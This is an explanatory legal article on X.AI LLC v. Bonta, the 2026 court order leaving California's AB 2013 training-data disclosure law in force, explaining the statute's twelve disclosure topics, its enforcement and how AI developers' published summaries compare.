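# xAI v. Bonta: the court ruling that left California's AI training data disclosure law in force

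## What did the court decide, and how did the case get there?

In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the US District Court for the Central District of California denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement of the law during the case. The law had taken effect on 1 January 2026, and it was still in force at the end of November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

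Bernal dated his order 4 March, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) appeared the same day. Many accounts date the ruling to 5 March, including Brittain's Reuters story, *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A spokesperson for the California Department of Justice told Reuters that the department "celebrates this key win". xAI had no immediate comment.

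### From the complaint to the order

Training data is the text, images, audio and other material from which a generative AI model learns the patterns it uses to produce new content. Developers gather this material into datasets, taking some from public websites and buying or licensing some, then clean it and convert it into numbers before training.

xAI started work on its own models in the spring of 2023, gave Grok-1 a limited release that November and had reached Grok-4 by July 2025. (The company has since taken the name SpaceXAI.) The defendant, Rob Bonta, is California's attorney general, and xAI sued him in his official capacity. That is the usual form for such a case. The Constitution mostly keeps private parties from suing a state itself in federal court, so a company that wants to stop a state law names the official who would enforce it.

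Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the 55-page complaint described AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It made three constitutional claims. The first was that requiring xAI to publish details of its datasets would destroy its trade secrets, and so take its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The second was that the law would force xAI to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The third was that AB 2013 is too vague about what a developer must publish to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

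xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to issue a permanent injunction, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Courts grant these remedies at the end of a case, which can be years away. The law was about to apply to xAI, so on 30 December the company posted a short disclosure, which it described as a precaution. It said the disclosure revealed no trade secrets and that there was a "material risk" California would find it insufficient.

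xAI sought quicker relief on 16 January 2026, two weeks after the law took effect. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to bar Bonta and his employees, agents and successors from enforcing AB 2013. Only the vagueness claim challenged the law on its face, meaning in all its applications. The speech and takings claims were as-applied challenges, in which xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional in its own circumstances. That choice mattered later because an as-applied claim depends on facts about the company that brings it.

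California filed its opposition on 2 February, and xAI replied on 9 February. Bernal heard argument on 23 February and then asked the state for a supplemental filing, which it submitted on 27 February. On 2 March, xAI objected that the state had not properly told the court and the company whether it planned any enforcement action, according to Law360's running list of reports on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). Bernal issued the order on 4 March, 65 days after xAI filed its complaint.

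### The test for a preliminary injunction

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits and to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the opponent is a government, courts tend to treat the last two requirements together, since the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

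Harm is irreparable when a later judgment cannot undo it. Money lost to a private party usually doesn't qualify, because a court can order that party to pay it back. xAI argued that its harm would be irreparable because no judgment could restore a trade secret once it was published. It also argued that it would have to find, catalogue and summarise information about every model it had released since 2022, which would cost more for older models, and that it could not recover this money from the state.

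Most of xAI's argument on harm and hardship, however, depended on the strength of its constitutional claims. xAI cited two rules that apply in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind California's federal judges. The loss of a constitutional right counts as irreparable harm even if it is brief, and a state suffers no recognised injury when a court stops it from violating the Constitution. Neither rule helps a plaintiff much unless the plaintiff has shown that the law is probably unconstitutional.

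The case therefore depended on likelihood of success. Ninth Circuit judges treat that factor as a threshold, and a judge who finds it unmet need not consider the other three. In the passage MLex quoted, Bernal wrote that xAI "does not satisfy this threshold inquiry" on its speech claim.

The threshold is high, but plaintiffs do meet it, including in cases against Bonta. In March 2025 another federal court in the state, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, barred enforcement of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law meant to protect children online (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). The plaintiff was NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies.

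A judge can also refuse an injunction for reasons that have little to do with the merits. This happened to xAI later in 2026, in a case that did not concern AB 2013. xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July over a ban on "nudification" technology, software that makes realistic intimate images of people. The ban was to take effect on 1 August. The court denied xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July (Moon, 2026, *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*) and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), a page on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against AI laws, gives the main grounds as xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm.

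### The "serious questions" alternative

Courts in the Ninth Circuit accept a second route to an injunction. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a plaintiff who cannot show a likely win may instead raise "serious questions" on the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. It must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest. On this sliding scale, the more the hardships favour the plaintiff, the less sure the judge has to be that it will win. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions describe a serious question as one that the judge cannot resolve at the injunction hearing and on which the plaintiff has a fair chance of winning.

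Bernal found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on speech, which sounds much like a fair chance, yet the second route did not save the motion. One reason may be that xAI relied on the ordinary four-part test and argued that it would probably win. The hardships look like the larger obstacle. In xAI's favour, a forced disclosure of real trade secrets could not be undone, while a few months' delay would do California little harm. Against it, the company had already posted a disclosure that it considered harmless, and it would face the further disclosures it feared only if the state first rejected that document.

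Its competitors' conduct did not help xAI's case either. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own summaries "without apparent difficulty and without litigation". A rival's willingness to publish shows little about what xAI would lose by doing the same. But xAI had to explain the difference, and a plaintiff that describes its secrets only in general terms will struggle to show that losing them would hurt it sharply more than an injunction would hurt the state.

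### The outcome on each claim

xAI did win one preliminary point, that it had standing to sue at all. It then fell short on all three of its constitutional claims, as PPC Land (2026) set out in its report of the order.

- **Taking:** Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but held that xAI's abstract pleading had not shown a likely win for its own.
- **Speech:** He treated the required summary as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than other speech, and found that xAI might well win but had not shown that it was likely to.
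- **Vagueness:** He held that the record was too undeveloped to show that xAI would probably succeed.

The taking claim drew the most direct criticism. In passages quoted by Bloomberg Law, Bernal wrote of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" and referred to the "heavy burden" on a plaintiff at this stage. He probably had in mind an example xAI used in its motion to explain why data sources are valuable, in which an AI developer trains on legal material from less obvious websites than its rivals use. xAI did not say that it was that developer. A company has reason to be vague about a secret in a public filing, but a judge cannot find that the secret exists without some description of it.

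### Why the refusal does not uphold the law

Bernal decided only that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, not that California was. If "likely" means better than even, a judge must refuse the injunction under the ordinary test whether he gives the plaintiff a 40 per cent chance or a 2 per cent chance. Those refusals have the same legal effect but suggest very different things about the law. On the speech claim, at least, Bernal's words put him closer to 40 per cent than to 2. Even his sharpest remark, that one of xAI's arguments strained credulity, was about a single point concerning what consumers can learn from a summary.

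Bernal ruled on the preliminary injunction about nine weeks after the complaint, without a trial. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that a judge's findings and legal conclusions on a preliminary injunction do not bind the court at trial, because the parties have had to argue in haste on incomplete evidence. Bernal limited his ruling in the same way, rejecting the taking claim "based on the Complaint as pled". *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes that passage from the order and concludes that it remains to be seen whether any of the challenges will succeed. Jones Walker likewise wrote that the court "was not blessing the law's constitutionality".

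An injunction from Bernal would have been just as provisional. It would not have struck down AB 2013, California could still have defended the law at trial, and a later judgment for the state would have lifted the order.

Some parts of the ruling will be easier for xAI to undo than others because they rest on a lack of evidence, which the company can try to supply. PPC Land identifies two questions on which fuller evidence might change the analysis: whether xAI's particular datasets and cleaning methods are trade secrets, and whether the law demands more disclosure than California needs to inform consumers. xAI could gather that evidence through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, and then renew its motion or go on to summary judgment or trial. The view that the summaries are commercial speech depends much less on facts about xAI, so new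 evidence about Grok's datasets would probably not change it, though a higher court could.

For now, xAI has the same duty to publish as every other developer the law covers, and California can enforce it. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. Bernal later paused the proceedings in his court until the appeal is over, which also delays the fact-finding that his order had deferred.

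## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) added two sections to the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines terms, and section 3111 contains the duty to publish, the twelve topics and three exemptions. The law is separate from SB 942, a 2024 law on tools for detecting AI-generated content, and from SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety practices of the largest developers.

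### Who must publish, and when

A developer is an individual, business or public body that builds an AI system for members of the public to use, or substantially modifies one, under the definition reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). A city that builds a chatbot for its residents fits this definition, and so does a programmer working alone. The definition excludes affiliates and a hospital's medical staff from "members of the public", so a tool that a company builds only for related companies falls outside the law.

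The duty to publish applies to generative AI, meaning AI that can produce synthetic content (such as text, images, video or audio) that resembles its training data in structure and character. This includes chatbots and image generators, but presumably not a bank's credit-scoring model, because it produces a score.

A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". It can result from retraining or from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A company that fine-tunes another company's model for public use can therefore become a developer itself. It apparently has to describe only the data it added, since section 3111 concerns data "used by the developer". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read an earlier draft of the bill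 the same way in *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), their analysis for its first hearing.

The first deadline, 1 January 2026, applied to systems released on or after 1 January 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the law covers almost every chatbot now in wide use. Since the deadline, a developer has had to post its documentation before making a new system or a substantial modification available to Californians. The duty applies whether or not users pay.

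Developers post the documentation on their own websites. They don't file it with the state, and the law creates no public register, so anyone checking compliance has to visit each developer's site.

The law defines "training" more broadly than engineers do. The term includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, so a developer must also account for data used only to measure how well a finished model performs. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to this while the bill was pending. The committee's staff partly agreed, writing that such datasets "are not fundamental to 'training'" and could go elsewhere in the bill, but the broad definition stayed in the law.

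### The twelve topics

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The twelve topics are a minimum, since the list opens with "including, but not limited to". The statute does not define "high-level", which became one of xAI's complaints.

A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, state whether it purchased or licensed them, and describe how they further the system's intended purpose. Because the law says "sources or owners," a developer that collected pages from the public web can name the web as its source without tracing the owner of each page.

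**Size and type.** The developer must give the number of data points in the datasets, but may use general ranges and may estimate the figures for "dynamic" datasets, which keep changing. The law doesn't expressly permit approximation on any other topic. The developer must also describe the types of data points, which means the kinds of labels used in labelled data, such as "spam" and "not spam", and the general characteristics of unlabelled data.

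The law doesn't specify which unit developers must count, so their totals are hard to compare. A 300-page book could be one data point, 300 data points or more than 100,000, depending on whether the developer counts books, pages or tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes.

The developer must disclose whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or whether they are entirely in the public domain. If even one item is protected, the developer must answer yes. Since copyright protects most web pages automatically, the answer will be yes for almost every model trained on the web. This disclosure does not have to list the protected works.

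**Personal data.** The developer must disclose whether the datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information, two terms defined in California's consumer privacy law. Personal information is information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household. The committee's analysis lists examples including names, IP addresses, browsing history and location. The definition excludes much of what people have made public themselves, so it can be hard to tell whether a collection of web pages includes personal information. Aggregate consumer information describes a group, with individual identities removed, such as the average grocery bill in a town.

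The developer must disclose whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. Cleaning includes removing duplicates, spam or pages in the wrong language.

The summary must give the period when the data were collected, include a notice if collection is ongoing, and give the dates the developer first used the datasets.

**Synthetic data.** The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation, which uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Explaining why it did so is optional. The committee's staff worried about model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on the output of other models accumulates their errors until its own output is useless.

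Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", and a developer can answer five of those with little more than a yes or no.

### An invented example

Suppose that a small company called Pepperleaf releases a model that writes recipes. It trained the model on three datasets:

- 2,140,000 recipe pages from 312 public websites
- 46,500 recipes licensed from one cookbook publisher, Quillet House
- 380,000 pairs of questions and answers, which Pepperleaf generated with another model from the licensed recipes

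Pepperleaf could publish the following summary. The company, the publisher and all the figures are invented.

| Topic | Pepperleaf's entry |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public English-language cooking websites; Quillet House; synthetic data made by Pepperleaf |
| Purpose | Web pages for variety; licensed recipes for tested quantities; synthetic pairs for answering cooks' questions |
| Number of data points | 1–5 million web pages; 10,000–100,000 licensed recipes; 100,000–1 million synthetic pairs |
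| Types of data points | Unlabelled text |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Includes copyrighted material |
| Purchased or licensed | Quillet House recipes licensed; no datasets purchased |
| Personal information | Yes: names in some readers' comments |
| Aggregate consumer information | No |
| Cleaning or processing | Yes: removed duplicates and dangerous advice, for accuracy and safety |
| Collection period | March 2024 to September 2025; collection has ended |
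| Dates of first use | Web pages, October 2025; licensed recipes, November 2025; synthetic pairs, January 2026 |
| Synthetic data generation | Yes |

By combining the rows, a reader can work out that the web supplied roughly half of the data points or more, and that Pepperleaf had no licence for that part. If the web pages are at the bottom of their range and the other two datasets at the top, the web supplied 1 million of 2.1 million data points, or 48 per cent. In the opposite case, it supplied 5 million of 5.11 million, or 98 per cent. (The true figure is 83 per cent.) The reader can also tell that the data should contain nothing from a cooking website after September 2025.

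A food blogger can learn from the summary that Pepperleaf may have used her recipes, but not whether it did, because the summary does not name the 312 websites. It also would not show whether one of them had supplied 900,000 pages, or 42 per cent of the web data.

The summary also omits how heavily Pepperleaf relied on each dataset. Developers often repeat their best material during training. If Pepperleaf used each licensed recipe 20 times and everything else once, the Quillet House recipes would be 1.8 per cent of the data points but 27 per cent of the material the model processed. That figure would be useful to a competitor, as would the list of websites and the rules for filtering out bad pages. The twelve topics don't expressly include any of these three things, though California and xAI disagree about how much detail the law requires.

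The law requires a summary of "the datasets", not of each one, so Pepperleaf could arguably have published less by giving one range for all three, such as 1 to 10 million data points. Readers then could not have estimated the web's share.

### Who is exempt

Section 3111 exempts three kinds of system. One is a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, a phrase that also comes from the privacy law. It includes detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety. Another is a system whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace. The word "sole" makes both exemptions narrow, so a general chatbot that a bank also uses to spot fraud does not qualify.

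The remaining exemption covers systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and made available only to a federal entity. A contractor that sold the same system to a state police force would lose the exemption.

Neither section contains a threshold based on a developer's revenue, its number of users or the computing power behind its model, so Pepperleaf has the same duty as Google. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are not exempt. The words "trade secret" do not appear in either section, so a developer that wants to protect one has to rely on the leeway in "high-level" and "general ranges", or go to court, as xAI did.

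### How the bill changed in the Legislature

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks, introduced the bill on 31 January 2024. In California a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes it to a legislator, but Irwin sponsored this one herself. TechNet, a technology lobbying group, had named her its legislator of the year in 2017, according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*.

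As the lawyer Haas pointed out, the text of AB 2013 contains no statement of purpose, so readers have to look for one in the legislative history. Irwin's explanation was that consumers' confidence in AI had not kept up with its adoption, and that they could use information about training data to judge a system, compare it with others or guard against its weaknesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the analysis for the June hearing, added other benefits, including finding bias and revealing privacy and copyright problems. That wider list may better describe what the summaries are useful for, but California has mainly relied on the consumer purpose in court.

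Among the bill's supporters, Oakland Privacy wanted to expose illegally or unethically gathered datasets, and the Concept Art Association called the industry's way of acquiring data "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory". Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told senators that people knew more about "what's in this pack of gum" than about AI models, according to the coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*. Oakland Privacy also warned that without rules on format, which the final law lacks, developers might publish documents so technical that only trained engineers could use them.

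Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and several banking and insurance associations opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. They argued that a developer's choice of data helps set it apart from its rivals, and that a list of training data shows little about how well a model will do a particular job. xAI later made both arguments in its lawsuit.

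The April version of the bill required a description of each dataset. Committee staff accepted that the separate answers might be harmless but feared that together they could let competitors "infer the precise data" behind a system. They proposed requiring a high-level summary of the datasets as a whole instead, and that wording became law. This is some evidence that legislators did not intend the summaries to expose trade secrets, though it does not settle whether the wording prevents it.

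In June the bill still applied to every kind of AI. The industry coalition complained that it might cover even simple statistical models. The bill also required developers to disclose sample values from the data and the dates when they last used each dataset. Staff had conceded in April that some companies might not have a record of those dates.

The last amendments to Irwin's bill, on 19 August, removed most of this. LexBlog reported at the time that they appeared to narrow the bill to generative AI. Open States (2024), a site that tracks state bills, lists no later amendment, so the other differences between the June text and the final law must date from the same day. The final law dropped the sample values and last-use dates, and it requires a statement of whether the data was cleaned, and why, instead of a description of the cleaning.

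These changes removed much of what some supporters had wanted from the bill. The California Labor Federation had backed it because employers were using AI systems to help decide whom to hire and how to rate workers. The amended bill no longer covered the many such systems that only score or rank people.

An August change removed a provision that would have helped developers. The June version let them describe older systems using information reasonably available to them, but the final text has only a January 2022 cut-off. The industry also failed to get the bill limited to high-risk systems or to have private lawsuits banned. Even so, no legislator voted against the bill in August. The Senate passed it 38–0, and the Assembly, which had passed it 56–8 in May, accepted the amended version 75–0.

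### Who can enforce it

AB 2013 contains no penalty and doesn't say who enforces it. As late as December 2025, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, described it as unclear which agency would enforce the law and what consequences a developer would face for publishing nothing.

The committee's April 2024 analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as the likely means of enforcement. Because "unlawful" covers violations of other statutes, a company that breaks AB 2013 in the course of business can face an unfair competition suit even though AB 2013 itself doesn't provide for lawsuits.

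The attorney general, district attorneys and some other local government lawyers can bring that suit. They can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, under the provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter* (2026). The California Attorney General also lists an injunction as a remedy, which here would probably mean an order to publish a summary or improve one.

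The penalty a developer could face depends on how a court counts violations. If a missing summary is one violation, the maximum is $2,500, a negligible amount for a company of xAI's size. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 Californian users, the maximum would be $250 million. California courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. But that case concerned misleading statements to patients and doctors, and a judge might treat a missing summary differently.

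Private lawsuits are possible but much less threatening. A private plaintiff must have "lost money or property" because of the unfair competition, according to the text on LegiPlex, a site that publishes bills. Someone who used a free chatbot would struggle to show that. A paying subscriber might argue that they would not have subscribed if they had seen an honest summary, and an artist would have to show a loss caused by the missing summary, not by the training itself. Successful plaintiffs can get an injunction and their money back, but not damages or civil penalties, according to the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws*, a table of remedies that includes the Unfair Competition Law.

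The Unfair Competition Law may also fail to reach some of the developers that AB 2013 covers. California courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" who can be sued under it, so it would not apply to a city with its own chatbot. A hobbyist who gives a model away could argue that doing so is not a business practice.

The state Justice Department, which the attorney general heads, asked for one position to enforce AB 2013, at $340,000 in 2025–26 and $329,000 a year after that, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The governor's proposed budget, in the California State Budget's *Department of Justice*, included the post among more than 6,000 in the department. The money was to come from a fund that holds penalties from unfair competition cases, which suggests that the department also expects to use the unfair competition law. The Legislature's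 budget analysts pointed out that AB 2013 had passed as a bill with no fiscal effect, but they did not object to the request.

On 30 November 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, Popular AI wrote that a developer "could face" an enforcement action, but it reported none against any company.

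## What have AI companies published under the law?

xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all posted something in response to AB 2013. Their summaries are mostly general, and some of the companies leave out answers that the law plainly asks for.

### xAI's disclosure

xAI posted its disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. In its motion for an injunction, xAI called this a "high-level, limited disclosure" and cited a document titled *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. That is an odd place to look for training data. The framework is a safety policy, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with SB 53, California's separate AI safety law. It explains, for example, how xAI tests whether Grok could help someone make a biological weapon. At one point xAI says it is "reasonably confident" that its models have not trained on sensitive, non-public nuclear information, but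 that isn't one of AB 2013's twelve topics.

The AB 2013 disclosure appears to be a short passage in the same file. Popular AI, which links to the file as xAI's California disclosure, reports that the disclosure lists broad categories of data, including public internet data, third-party material and user data. A reader who stopped after the safety policy could easily conclude that xAI had published nothing under AB 2013.

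In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the writer Tyler Johnston found xAI's disclosure about as vague as OpenAI's. It is still more than xAI was credited with disclosing shortly before the law took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers on what they disclose, found them "opaque on training data". According to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, xAI scored zero on the index's indicator for how a developer acquires data, for instance by crawling the web, licensing collections or using data from its own products.

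### How the other summaries compare

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words. Meta's page has twelve headings that match the law's twelve topics, but it never mentions California. Johnston considers Anthropic's document the longest and in many respects the most detailed.

The table compares these three companies' answers on the main topics. Anthropic's are as Johnston quotes or describes them.

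| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All its systems | Claude models generally | All its generative AI, including models it releases for others to use |
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, trainers; none named | Public web, commercial providers; none named | Public and licensed data; names Facebook and Instagram posts |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | "Trillions of tokens" |
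| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data | Mostly unlabelled text, images, audio and video; gives examples of labels |
| Copyright | May include protected data | May include protected data | Depends on the data and the law |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include it | May include it, if its sources do | May include it |
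| Collection period | Since about 2018, continuing | Refers readers to model cards for public data; the rest is continuing | Continuing; no start date |
| First use | 2021 | No date | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Refers to data generated internally | Yes, and explains why |

Google's statement is also brief and covers products including Ads, Search, YouTube and Gemini, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Google says that its datasets "may include or reference" material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and that it uses them under licences or as the law allows. It is more direct than its rivals about personal data, saying that some of its datasets do include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", although the "and/or" leaves it unclear which. OpenAI says only that some of its data may include personal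 information, and Meta says that its datasets may include names and other details that people share publicly or give to its AI features.

The only named sources in the table are Meta's own products. The rest are categories, such as public data or data from partners, and a reader who already knew how companies build chatbots would learn very little from them. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many smaller developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so this practice may spread. Inflection AI used similar categories in its *Training Data Transparency Statement*, dated 22 December 2025: publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. The company explained the datasets' purpose by citing its mission to combine emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence".

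**Size.** "Trillions" is very loose, even for one of the general ranges that the law allows. It could mean 2 trillion or 900 trillion. Anthropic's "billions" looks too low. Johnston points out that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens, and estimates that Anthropic's figure is too small by a factor of at least 10,000. That estimate assumes "billions" means only a few billion. If Anthropic used as much data as Meta did for Llama 3, the factor could be anywhere from 15 to 15,000, depending on how many billions one assumes. "Billions" could also be literally true, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion. Meta has been more precise elsewhere. The Stanford index listed it among five developers that disclosed how much data they used to build the models it assessed.

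**Dates.** Of the three companies, only OpenAI gives years. It says it first used its datasets in 2021, which is puzzling because it released GPT-3, trained on large amounts of web text, in 2020. Presumably it means the datasets behind systems released since January 2022, the systems the law covers. Anthropic says the documentation for each model gives the collection period for public data. Johnston checked the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest public model, and found neither a collection period nor a date of first use.

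Each company gives some useful detail. Besides the years OpenAI gives, Meta says its labels may record sentiment, topic, safety or human ratings, and that it makes synthetic data partly to fill gaps where it has too little real data. Anthropic separates human preference data from safety and adversarial data, and Shen and colleagues say it gives more detail than OpenAI or Google on how it acquires and processes data. These details mostly concern methods the whole industry uses. They are probably the easiest to publish, since a competitor would learn little from them.

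### What the law demands and what critics want

The clearest shortfalls are in the dates. Neither Anthropic nor Meta gives the required dates of first use. Meta says there is "no single date on which all datasets were first used", but the law requires dates in the plural, so this doesn't explain why Meta couldn't list several, or at least the earliest. Meta's answer on collection has the same problem, because even continuous collection has a start date.

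The law seems to want a firmer answer than "may include" on the topics that begin with "whether". A company with trillions of tokens might not know whether they include aggregate consumer information, but they almost certainly include copyrighted material. Meta's answer is even weaker than "may". It says that the status of its data will depend on the data and on how intellectual property law applies to it, which would be true of any dataset.

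It is less clear whether one summary can cover every system. Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to document the data used to train "the generative artificial intelligence system or service" before each release. The singular suggests that each system needs its own summary. A developer could argue that one summary is enough if it is accurate for every system it covers. But a summary can be accurate for a company as a whole without showing readers what data went into the product they use. OpenAI's summary, for instance, doesn't identify which of its systems were trained on audio.

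Companies can evidently summarize the training data for a single model. Under European Union law, OpenAI published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases in that model's lifecycle. xAI published a similar summary for Grok 4.5.

Some criticism of the summaries is about information AB 2013 doesn't require. Johnston would like the law to cover child sexual abuse material, information about biological weapons and the steps developers take to filter such data out, but acknowledges that it doesn't. The law also doesn't require developers to say whether they obtained their data lawfully. Johnston objects that Anthropic doesn't mention the pirated books revealed in litigation that led to a $1.5 billion settlement. A pirate library would be a source under the law if Anthropic used it to train a covered model, but downloading books without training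 on them would not trigger the duty to disclose.

Johnston's point about scanned books is stronger. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" so that it could scan them, which destroyed the copies. Anthropic's summary describes web data and data from third parties under commercial arrangements. Anthropic may count buying a printed book as a commercial arrangement, but few readers would guess that from the wording.

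Johnston also wants to know whether Claude trained on every video on YouTube, which is harder to classify. YouTube is a source in the ordinary sense, but a developer could argue that listing "the public web" is enough for a high-level summary.

The title of Johnston's article refers to another complaint. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified all of Anthropic's summary as AI-written, and the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Johnston puts the probability of AI authorship at about 99.99 per cent, because Pangram's makers report that it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000. But that error rate alone doesn't give the probability, which also depends on how likely Anthropic was to use AI in the first place. The law doesn't require a human author anyway. Missing dates are better evidence of non-compliance than Pangram's result or the leftover "DRAFT",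 though "DRAFT" is better evidence of carelessness than Pangram's result.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright. That standard is much higher than the statute's, and a developer could address all twelve topics accurately without meeting it. The researchers partly blame the law, which they argue requires too little to achieve its supporters' aims.

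### Studies of compliance

No 2026 study seems to have systematically scored a sample of developers on their compliance with AB 2013. In January, Shen and colleagues published a short case study comparing three companies' summaries, without scores. Johnston focuses on one company. The Stanford index uses scores, but its 2025 edition came out before the law took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline.

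Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* comes closest to a systematic comparison, but it covers 11 summaries published under the EU's AI Act rather than California's law. The EU summaries are easier to compare because regulators supply a template with boxes to tick. Maynard finds that the template's size bands still often group very different models together. The top band for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens.

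AB 2013 provides no template for the summaries, and California keeps no register of the developers it covers, so nobody knows how many there are. A researcher would first have to work out which developers the law covers. The researcher could then assess how well the summaries they found answered the law's twelve topics, but would struggle to determine what share of developers had published nothing.

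### An illustrator's search

Popular AI uses the example of an illustrator to explain what people can learn from the summaries. Suppose she posted a drawing on her website in 2023 and wants to know whether Grok trained on it. Her search shows how much the summaries can help someone with a specific question.

She starts with xAI's California disclosure, if she can find it. "Public internet data" could include her website or almost any other. The third-party material could include the drawing if she once sold it to a picture library that later licensed its collection to xAI. The data from users could include it if she uploaded it to Grok herself. She has learned several ways the drawing might have reached xAI, and she can't rule out the most likely one, the web.

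Popular AI notes that a summary may also give her a collection period to check, which would help if the period ended before she posted the drawing. But the large developers rarely give an end date. If she were asking about ChatGPT, she would learn that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and hasn't stopped. Those dates exclude almost no drawings, since even a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) working in 2018 would have picked up older drawings that were still online.

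xAI's European summaries take her a little further. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, xAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and Maynard notes that it also chose the largest available band for images. In an August update for Grok 4.6, xAI said that its third-party data included "licensed visual content" and "creator-sourced content", but it listed no private dataset by name. It did name its crawler, the xAI Web Crawler.

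If her website logs its visitors and the crawler identifies itself accurately, she can search the log for the crawler's name to see whether it requested the page with her drawing. A match would suggest that xAI had copied the drawing, though xAI might have discarded it while cleaning the data. If there is no match, xAI could still have got the drawing from a fan's repost or from a dataset that someone else assembled.

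She could also ask Grok to draw the picture. If it failed, that would prove very little, because a model can memorise something without reproducing it on request, as Shen and colleagues explain. A near-perfect copy would be much better evidence than a picture that merely resembled her style, which Grok might have learned from other artists.

She needs a service that lets her submit the drawing and tells her whether it is in the training data. Shen and colleagues call this "membership access" and place it a level above the descriptions that AB 2013 requires. Doing this well would be difficult because the search would have to recognise cropped, resized and recoloured copies. A developer that searched only for exact matches could honestly answer no despite having trained on several altered copies.

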